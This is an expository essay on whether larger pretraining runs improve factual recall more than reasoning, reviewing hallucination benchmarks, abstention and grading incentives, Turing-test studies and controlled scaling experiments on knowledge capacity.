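o1 improved on GPT-4o in a different way. Its hallucination rate was 17.8 points lower, about half because it got more questions right and half because it abstained on 9%. GPT-4.5 knew much more than o1, but when it didn't know an answer it nearly always gave a wrong one. With o1's readiness to abstain, it would have been wrong on about 31% of the questions instead of 37%.

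The PersonQA results are clearer still, although the system card defines its measures loosely. It describes the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if the accuracy and hallucination rates both counted only attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, and GPT-4o's add up to 80%. Both rates are probably shares of all questions. If so, GPT-4.5 guessed more readily than GPT-4o, giving a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. Better recall lowered GPT-4.5's hallucination rate by about 36 points relative to GPT-4o's, and the extra guessing added about 3 back. GPT-4.5 answered far more questions correctly than o1, but their hallucination rates were almost the same, at 19% and 20%, because o1 abstained on a quarter of the questions.

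OpenAI's claim that scale reduced hallucination is therefore right in one sense. Subject to the doubts about GPT-4o as a baseline, the larger pretraining run was probably the main reason recall improved, and better recall left fewer questions for GPT-4.5 to get wrong. There is no sign that the larger run made the model more likely to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong.

A larger model could in principle be better at recognizing when its answer is likely to be wrong. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models to state their confidence in each answer, and by asking each question 100 times to see whether the most common answer was more likely to be right the more often it appeared. GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy better than GPT-4o mini's did, and o1-preview's did better than o1-mini's, though all four models overstated their accuracy. But better-calibrated confidence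 evidently doesn't make a model abstain more, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both abstained on only about 1% of the questions.

### Why base models make up facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for both halves of this pattern. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

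In the first part of their argument, Kalai and colleagues use the base model as a true-or-false classifier. The classifier sorts a large set of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half false ones picked at random. It labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that when the model generates text, its rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Intuitively, if the model's probabilities don't separate false statements from true ones, it is likely to generate false ones too.

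Some statements are easy to classify because they follow a pattern. Correct spelling is one example, and large models rarely misspell words. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen it can't do better than chance. But in the training text, a date almost always follows words like "her birthday is", so a model that predicts that text well will also give a date.

How many such facts are missing from the training data? Kalai and colleagues borrow an estimate from Alan Turing. If you draw a sample of things, the share of the sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next draw will be something new. Applied to birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%,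 is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With a billion examples, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so 20% becomes 19%.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Kalai and colleagues show why δ, their measure of miscalibration, should be small after pretraining. If it were large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would lower the loss, and training would already have done that. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a connection between calibration and false statements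 in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but their proof did not cover prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

The formula has no term for the number of parameters and applies to any training method, so a larger model trained on the same text can't get below the limit while it stays calibrated. But a small model may be well above the limit because it fails to store facts that it saw several times, and more parameters could help with those. Adding more text repeats some facts that had appeared only once, but it also brings in new facts that appear only once.

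Kalai and colleagues derive this result for an idealised case in which the training text contains no errors, each fact can be stated in only one way and the facts are completely random. The first two assumptions probably make the limit too low. The third makes it too high for facts that a model can partly infer, such as a person's nationality from their name.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

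The proof does not imply that a finished model must hallucinate. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make anything up. It would predict text poorly, but post-training doesn't have to preserve good prediction.

Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the way developers grade their models. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention score zero, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. They checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

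"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and abstaining earns 0. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right should then abstain, since answering would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. At 90%, answering and abstaining would earn the same average score.

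Guessing can fall sharply without any gain in knowledge. According to OpenAI's article, o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A later small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Its hallucination rate was 49 points lower, twice the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, while its recall was slightly worse.

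Reasoning training might help models abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than the GPT-4o models because they could use their reasoning to detect when they lacked an answer. In Wei and colleagues' results, o1-mini abstained on 28.5% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on 0.9%, although they got about the same share right. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, hardly ever abstained, so reasoning training alone is not enough to make a model abstain.

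The grading explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Anthropic's models are graded on the same benchmarks yet abstain far more than most of OpenAI's and Google's. Developers evidently have considerable freedom in how cautious they make a model, regardless of how leaderboards score it.

### Tests that count abstentions separately

SimpleQA Verified, Google's shorter version of SimpleQA, makes these differences easy to see. Haas and colleagues reported the share of questions each model attempted and the share it got right. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share it got wrong. The table shows three model families. The developers don't publish the sizes, but the first model listed in each family is presumably the largest and the last the smallest.

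| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% |

The larger models know more in all three families. Wrong answers follow no such rule. Among the Gemini models, which mostly guess, the largest is wrong least often. Among the GPT-5 models the largest is wrong most often, because it attempts nearly everything and the two smaller ones abstain on more than half the questions. Opus 4 gives the fewest wrong answers of all eight and gets barely a fifth right. (All of this is without search. Haas and colleagues found that models with access to tools got nearly everything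 right, which is a much cheaper remedy than a larger pretraining run.)

According to OpenAI's article, abstaining may even be easier for a small model. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can say so when asked a question in that language, but a model with some knowledge has to assess whether it has enough to answer.

A larger test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), showed the same pattern in more models. The researchers, who worked for the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, used an automated system running on GPT-5 to generate 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They instructed each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer deducts one, and an abstention scores zero, which corresponds to a confidence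 target of 50%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

Their hallucination rate, unlike OpenAI's, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model did not get fully right, which is almost the same as g in the formula above. By this definition, GPT-4.5's rate on SimpleQA would be 99%, and GPT-4o's would be somewhere between 98% and 100%. Depending on the definition, the same answers can therefore support the claim that hallucination fell by two-fifths or that it didn't fall at all.

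Among models whose parameters are public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The leading closed models varied just as much. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% right, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right with a rate of just under half, and came first overall. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got 16% right but had a rate of 26%, and in total it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.

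Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's accuracy came from its very large number of parameters, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion, and from the compute used to pretrain it. This is a guess about one model, but it fits the trend among open models. Artificial Analysis instead attributed the lead of Anthropic's models to their low hallucination rates.

Newer models have kept learning more facts without necessarily guessing less. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released in late 2025, reached 54% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 88%. The article describes that rate as a share of all answers, which can't be right because the two figures total more than 100%. Under Jackson and colleagues' definition, the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions. Although the test was designed to penalize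 guessing, the model knew enough to score 13, the best result at the time, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 10.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and released the rest as version 1.1. Most models score lower on it than on the original, which the company attributes to the change in questions. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared to determine whether the models of 2026 hallucinate less than those of 2025. But the number of questions that had become too easy suggests that recall has kept improving.

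### A better conversationalist

Tone is harder to measure than recall. OpenAI asked human testers to choose between answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4.5 in 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of cases across three categories of query, which are modest majorities over an older and much cheaper model. OpenAI did not say how many testers took part or how many queries they judged. The testers' preferences may also reflect the content of the answers as much as their tone.

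The announcement illustrates GPT-4.5's "EQ", or emotional intelligence, with a user who is having a hard time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with two or three sympathetic sentences and asks whether the user would like to talk or be distracted. The answer shown for comparison is a numbered list of six pieces of advice. Most people would probably prefer the first, but fine-tuning can teach a model of any size to give short replies instead of lists.

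The evidence is better on whether GPT-4.5 can sound like a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which tested GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

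Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, not the real person, to be the human in 73% of its games. But it had a page of instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. With a prompt containing only some background information and the instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, its success rate fell to 36%. The persona instructions thus raised GPT-4.5's rate by 37 points with no change to its parameters. They also raised Llama's rate from 38% to 56%.

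Without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed as human no more often than Llama, which used roughly a seventh of its training compute. It passed more often than GPT-4o, which interrogators took for human in 21% of games. Pooling both groups of participants gives a gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o of about 14 points, with a rough 95% interval of 3 to 25. Neither OpenAI model was significantly more convincing than ELIZA (23%) under these conditions. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

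With the persona, GPT-4.5 was 17 points ahead of Llama, so it played the part better. That might come from its larger pretraining run, since a model that has learned more from text by many kinds of people could imitate one of them more convincingly. It might equally come from training in following instructions. Jones and Bergen did not test GPT-4o with the persona, so we can't tell from their study how much better GPT-4.5 is than GPT-4o at playing it. They chose the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama because these did best in a preliminary round with seven models and five prompts.

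An older test gives only a rough comparison. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk to either a person or a machine, not both. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. GPT-4.5 later beat real people in a version that is probably harder for a machine, but the prompts and post-training had again changed along with the size of the model.

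The interrogators' reasons make the result even weaker evidence about pretraining. They mostly mentioned style and conversational flow, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Those who chose a witness because it lacked some piece of knowledge tended to be right. The persona also required the model not to show wide knowledge of the world, which was GPT-4.5's clearest gain from its larger run.

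OpenAI links the improvement in tone to post-training. It says it developed new techniques for training large models with data derived from smaller ones, and that these improved GPT-4.5's "steerability, understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". OpenAI doesn't explain what the data was. If smaller models wrote example replies, they could already produce at least some of the tone that users liked in GPT-4.5. If they only rated replies, GPT-4.5 may have had to produce the tone itself, and a larger pretraining run could have helped it do so. The announcement doesn't compare a large and a small model that had the same post-training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the warmer tone came from scale.

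## Do facts and reasoning scale differently in controlled experiments?

Released models such as GPT-4.5 differ from other models in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a larger pretraining run. Researchers can isolate it better by training their own series of models and changing one thing at a time, such as the number of parameters. In these experiments, recall and reasoning often respond differently to scale. Extra parameters improve recall quite reliably, but their effect on reasoning depends on where in the network they are added, how much text the model trains on and what the researchers count as reasoning.

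### The Gopher models

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported the pattern more than three years before GPT-4.5. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion. All six trained on 300 billion tokens from the same dataset, so the larger models used more compute only because they had more parameters. On each of 152 tasks, the paper compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models, which was usually the one with 7.1 billion parameters, about a fortieth of Gopher's size.

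Gopher did more than 25% better than smaller models on 79 tasks, up to 25% better on 57, and no better on 16. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 25% correct counts as 25%. They were largest in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. They were much smaller in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, although the smaller models had already done fairly well on common sense. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

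The scores below come from two collections of multiple-choice tests. MMLU has exams in 57 subjects, with four options per question, and BIG-bench is a large and varied set of tasks.

| Test | 7.1 billion parameters | Gopher (280 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| World religions (MMLU) | 30.4% | 84.2% |
| High-school government and politics (MMLU) | 38.9% | 83.9% |
| General knowledge (BIG-bench) | 53.0% | 93.9% |
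| Global facts (MMLU) | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| High-school mathematics (MMLU) | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Abstract algebra (MMLU) | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| Formal logic (MMLU) | 18.3% | 35.7% |
| Logic grid puzzles (BIG-bench) | 31.0% | 35.1% |
| Logical arguments (BIG-bench) | 13.6% | 59.1% |

In high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, Gopher did no better than guessing. It also gained little on the tasks that BIG-bench labels as multi-step, which include the logic grid puzzles. But reasoning tasks didn't always gain less than knowledge tasks. The score for logical arguments more than quadrupled, though the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 questions. Formal logic gained 17 points, while global facts, which seems to test pure recall, gained only 7.

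Multiple-choice exams are also a poor way to trace the growth of knowledge. In college biology, the three smaller models with published exam scores all got 27.1%, and Gopher got 70.8%, but knowledge grew more gradually than that. On TriviaQA, where a model must produce the answer itself, recall rose at every step in size, from 1% for the smallest model to 36% at 7.1 billion parameters and 57% for Gopher. The smaller models evidently knew many facts but could hardly use them to choose between lettered options. Scores on RACE, a reading test that supplies the relevant passage, jumped in the same way, from 31% to 72% on the high-school version. Part of Gopher's gain on the knowledge exams therefore probably came from handling exam questions better. This makes its mathematics scores more striking, because they were no better than guessing even though Gopher could handle the format.

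Other conditions also made reasoning harder. Rae and colleagues took the option the model rated most probable immediately after the question as its answer, so it couldn't write out intermediate steps. Code made up only 3% of the training text, and they suspected that the models split numbers into tokens badly. The experiment also came almost three years before the first reasoning models. It shows that a base model of 2021 could do little mathematics without writing out steps, which is too narrow a finding to establish that scale doesn't improve reasoning.

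### The best model size for a fixed budget

The Gopher models all trained on the same amount of text, so their scores can't show whether mathematics would have gained more from extra text than from extra parameters. Roberts and colleagues studied the trade-off between text and parameters for knowledge and code, using nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters.

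Roberts and colleagues used the formula C = 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text. With 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for example, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, but one with 200 million can train on only 5 billion. Loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because models that are too small can't learn enough from their text and models that are too large don't see enough of it. The researchers fitted a parabola to the results at each budget, took its lowest point as the best model size, and then fitted a power law to the best sizes across all nine budgets.

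Developers usually find this optimum from the loss on general text. Roberts and colleagues instead found it separately for 19 datasets, nine on knowledge and ten on code. The knowledge datasets included TriviaQA and a reading test with its passages removed, and the code datasets included SWE-bench and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers measured the loss on the correct answer, not whether the model would give it. They looked for patterns in about half of the datasets and checked them on the other half, which reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern.

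On all the knowledge datasets, the best model for a given compute budget was larger and trained on less text than the optimum for general text, which Roberts and colleagues took from Meta's work on Llama 3, while on all the code datasets it was smaller and trained on more text. The difference on knowledge datasets was clearest at the smaller budgets.

The mix of training data could also explain the difference. About 58% of the documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code, so a model might have needed more text to see enough code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual documents from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to 84%, training 16 models on each mix. Increasing the share of relevant data lowered the loss on each skill and raised its optimal model size, so the mix accounts for part of the difference. But when knowledge and code had the same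 share of the data, the optimal model size was still larger for knowledge, and it rose faster as that share increased.

Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. A model can use one rule of Python syntax to predict millions of programs, but knowing a person's birthday helps it predict very little else. If each parameter can store only a limited number of bits, a model needs more parameters to store more birthdays. They also found that benchmarks covering many programming languages favoured larger models than Python benchmarks did, perhaps because the less common languages appear too rarely for a small model to compress them well.

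The data mix could matter more than the size of the run. With enough extra code, models at the smallest budget reached a lower loss on code than models at the next budget did with the original mix. The two optima coincided when code was about 2.1 times as common as factual text, or 2.7 times on the held-out datasets. Whether a larger run favours knowledge therefore depends partly on the data mix.

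These results are limited evidence about reasoning, even though the paper's title contrasts it with knowledge. Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in because reasoning is hard to define, and they acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. Predicting a correct program takes a lot of recall, such as the names of library functions. Their knowledge set includes college physics and logical fallacies, which may require reasoning. The score is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, because a model can make a known solution more probable by learning its style and layout without getting better at finding solutions.

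An optimum also doesn't show how much performance would improve with a larger compute budget, only how best to divide a given budget between parameters and text. Code performance could benefit more from extra text than from extra parameters and still improve as fast as knowledge when both increase. The largest budget was only about a seven-thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. The experiments with different data mixes used only the smallest budget, because repeating them at the larger ones would have meant training well over 1,000 more models.

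### More experts or wider layers

A mixture-of-experts model can gain parameters without much more computation. Each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Mixture of Parrots* to separate the effects of storage and computation. They compared mixtures of 8 to 64 experts, two active per token, with dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

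Jelassi and colleagues first tested pure memorisation. They trained models on artificial phone books of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and recorded the largest book from which each model could recall at least 90% of the numbers. Capacity increased with total parameters, regardless of how many were active. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

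The second test gave the models the connections in a network of 50 points and asked for the shortest path between two of them. The test networks were new, so the models couldn't answer by recalling training examples. Adding experts did little to improve accuracy. Accuracy instead rose with the number of active parameters, which in this experiment depended on the model's width.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved a version of this contrast for models with a single layer. Suppose a model has to memorise an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n examples. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, and a model with W parameters of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) functions, so W must be at least n/c. A mixture-of-experts model needs about as much total storage, but it can divide the examples among its experts and use only a small part of that storage for each example.

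Dividing the work among experts doesn't help with problems like deciding whether two points in a network share a neighbour. The layer has to combine information about both points' connections, and if it is too narrow, not enough of that information reaches any expert. With the same total number of parameters, a mixture of K experts has only 1/√K of a dense model's width, so a mixture of 64 experts is an eighth as wide. If the network of points is large enough and the mixture has enough experts, a dense model can solve the problem but a mixture of the same total size can't. The proof covers only one layer, and real models have dozens, which can pass information along in stages.

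The pattern nevertheless held in 20-layer models that Jelassi and colleagues pretrained on about 65 billion tokens, some on general text and some on mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on tests of world knowledge, but did worse on tests of common sense and mathematics. Larger mixtures also had a bigger gap between their performance on mathematics problems from their training data and on new ones, which suggests that they relied more on memorisation. The categories are again imperfect, because two of the five knowledge tests, HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions, contain many questions that require combining facts.

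Dense models did improve at common sense and mathematics as they grew wider, so larger models reasoned better when the extra parameters added computation. The result also changes when models are compared at the same loss instead of the same size. At equal loss, the mixtures reasoned about as well as the dense models and recalled more facts, so two models can reach the same loss with different amounts of knowledge.

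### Taking parameters away

Researchers can also shrink a trained model and see which abilities it loses first. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed growing shares of the weights (the parameters that multiply numbers passing through the network) from models of up to 33 billion parameters. Their main method adjusts the remaining weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible, without retraining the whole model.

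They counted an ability as preserved if accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value. They could remove only 30% of the weights before recall on TriviaQA fell further than that, and 40% for a second recall test. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the limit rose to 50% or 60%, depending on the dataset. It reached 70% when the passage gave a made-up answer that the model had to repeat instead of the true one. After losing 60% of their weights, the models could also still learn a simple rule for sorting examples into two groups from examples in the prompt alone.

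Jin and colleagues report the same contrast between separately trained models of different sizes, so it isn't just a side effect of removing weights. It also fits a Gopher result in which Rae and colleagues asked models to check factual claims. Going from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters improved accuracy only slightly when the prompt included the evidence, but accuracy kept rising with size when it didn't.

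However, using information in a prompt isn't multi-step reasoning. Copying an answer from a passage takes one step, and learning a sorting rule from examples is closer to statistics than to solving a competition problem. The 70% figure may also be too high, because a model that has forgotten the true answer has less to override. The experiment is good evidence that recall needs many parameters, but it doesn't show that a smaller model can work through a long problem as well as a larger one.

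### Memorising and generalising

Large models might store facts so easily that they have less need to find the patterns behind them. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence for this. It examines property induction, the habit of extending a fact from one thing to similar things. For example, people told that robins have a certain kind of bone expect it in sparrows more than in whales.

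Sobotka and colleagues tested induction with eight invented things that had nonsense names, because real animals already appeared in the models' training data. They gave the things properties that implied a family tree, with four pairs at the lowest level. They then mixed sentences about these properties into ordinary text and continued pretraining existing models on it. One property appeared with only one member of a pair. The researchers measured induction as the difference between the log-probability the model assigned to that property for the other member and the log-probability it assigned to properties that the text had given only to things outside the pair.

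The models learned to generalise along the family tree, although no sentence mentioned any categories. But with the same training text, larger models generalised less, both among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and between two OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion. Larger Pythia models also memorised the stated facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues hypothesise that small models rely on shared categories because they can't memorise every fact separately in time, whereas large models can. The results don't prove that faster memorisation causes weaker generalisation.

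More pretraining had the opposite effect from more parameters. When Sobotka and colleagues introduced the invented facts later in pretraining, after a model had trained on more ordinary text, the model generally showed stronger induction. They tested this at fixed sizes, with a Pythia model of 160 million parameters and an OLMo 2 model of 1 billion.

It is also debatable whether weaker induction is a failure. The training text mentioned the special property thousands of times for one member of a pair and never for the other, so a model that predicts this text well should learn that only the first member has it. The larger models may have learned their training data more accurately rather than become worse at generalising. Property induction is also a simple inference from similarity, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are worse at reasoning through several dependent steps.

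In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) analysed more than 25,000 chains of thought written by two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Anderson tracked how each model's internal state changed from token to token, then counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation. For legal questions, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. For science it barely changed (237 and 235), and for mathematics it was 501 in both. The states for code formed more distinct clusters in the larger model. Anderson takes this to mean that scale reorganises reasoning about law and code but not about mathematics and science.

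This is weak evidence about ability. The comparison covers only two models, which come from different versions of Llama and had different post-training. It also measures the shape of their internal states, not whether their answers were right. A model could become much better at mathematics while using the same number of directions. Three of the results are also exactly 501, so the measurement may have reached an upper limit, which would hide any further change.

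### From small runs to frontier runs

The Gopher results show that extrapolating from small models can be misleading. Someone who saw only the three smaller models' biology scores would have concluded that scale adds no knowledge of biology. Gopher's flat mathematics scores could have been a similar temporary plateau. Some later models that weren't trained as reasoning models, including GPT-4.5, have done far better on much harder problems, but they differed from Gopher in more than scale, and they could write out their steps.

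The effect that Roberts and colleagues found may also matter less in large runs. Meta's researchers found that the U-shaped curves become flatter as the budget grows, so choosing the wrong model size does less harm. Roberts and colleagues' estimates of the best model size also varied less at larger budgets. Depending on which general text or code they used to measure the loss, the estimates differed by more than 30% at the smallest budget but by little more than 10% at the three largest. Still, a difference that shrinks across nine small budgets might not disappear at GPT-4's scale, let alone reverse.

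Small runs are more useful for predicting the effects of a particular design choice. Outsiders guess that GPT-4.5 had roughly twice GPT-4's active parameters and twice its training text. If so, the results for knowledge and code give little reason to expect that knowledge improved much more than reasoning, because parameters and text grew by about the same factor. But if GPT-4.5 was a mixture of experts with about ten times as many total as active parameters, the phone-book experiment suggests that it could store far more facts than a dense model with the same computation per token. Much of its strong recall would then come from its design, and a larger run with wider layers could have improved reasoning more.

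## Why do more parameters keep adding facts?

The usual explanation, which Roberts and colleagues suggested for knowledge and code, is that a model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information and that facts are harder to compress than procedures. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, but a model that has learned to add column by column doesn't need to store each answer. The founding years of football clubs follow no such rule, so the model has to store every one. On this account, extra parameters always make room for more facts, while reasoning needs the extra room much less. Controlled experiments support the claim about facts. It is less clear how many of the largest models' errors come from missing facts, since these models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

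### How many bits a parameter holds

A model's knowledge capacity is the number of bits of fact it can store. Choosing one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no fact takes 1 bit and a birthday about 8.5. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, then wrote the biographies in varied wording. The researchers trained models from scratch on only these biographies. They calculated the fewest bits each model could have stored, given its accuracy, and divided that by its number of parameters.

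The program drew on 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, and gave each person one of two pronouns. One biography therefore contains

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits

plus a few more for the name. The working city adds almost nothing because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. A model can learn 263 headquarters once and then work out the city for millions of people, a saving that isn't available for their birthdays.

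After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store 2 billion bits, enough for about 40 million people at 50 bits each. With six attributes per person, that is 240 million facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. This is only a guess because it depends on their belief that about 20 billion words of such text hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

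The figure of 2 bits per parameter barely changed with the depth or width of the network, and models came close to it even without their feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer where other researchers have located stored facts. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture of 32 experts lost only about a quarter of its capacity per parameter while using under 9% of its parameters for each token, in line with the phone-book experiment of Jelassi and colleagues. After fine-tuning, the models could also use the facts they had stored to answer direct questions about people and compare their birthdays.

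However, the models reached 2 bits per parameter only when the training text stated each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by only 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, so models can learn which sources contain useful facts. Much of the web is junk, and most facts appear on it rarely, so real models must store far less than 2 bits per parameter of rare facts. A larger pretraining run can help even without a larger model, because more text means more exposures to each fact.

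In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model could predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset until the model was full, then levelled off. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on a different family of small transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the model, the data and the training. But the capacity explanation requires only that capacity grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which all three studies found.

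### The long tail

Recall scores tend to grow with the logarithm of model size, rising by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in parameters, even if ten times the parameters can store ten times the facts. This is probably because some facts appear in text far more often than others. Zipf's law roughly describes this kind of distribution: the k-th most common item appears about 1/k as often as the most common, so the second appears about half as often.

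Suppose that there are a billion facts, that their frequencies follow this law and that a model stores the K most common ones. The share of all mentions that concern a fact the model has stored is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10⁹) ≈ (ln K + 0.58) / 21.3

If people ask about facts as often as text mentions them, a model that stores a million facts can answer 68% of their questions, one that stores 10 million can answer 78%, and one that stores 100 million can answer 89%. Each increase adds about 11 points, but the first takes 9 million more facts and the second takes 90 million.

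The shape of the curve depends on how the tester chooses questions. If the tester picks them at random from the billion facts, a fact mentioned once is as likely to come up as a famous one, and the score is proportional to K. The model with 100 million facts would get 10%, and the one with a million would get 0.1%. If the tester instead takes equal numbers of questions from each tenfold band of rarity, the score again grows with the logarithm of K. Most factual benchmarks include both easy and obscure questions, so they probably behave more like the second case, where a modest gain in score can reflect a very large number of additional facts.

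### Recall and size in 93 open models

Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, tested these ideas on released models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. Many of the harder ones ask for facts from Wikidata, such as a museum's founding year. Others name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one piece of their work. Li sorted the questions into tiers by which of six landmark models answered them correctly. For example, a question belongs in tier 4 if a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 32 billion did not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer.

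Li then scored 93 models whose developers publish their sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and this straight-line relationship with the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, the curves start at different sizes, and the average of seven such curves is close to a straight line. This explains the result better than Li's claim that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically, because under a power law that number grows much faster.

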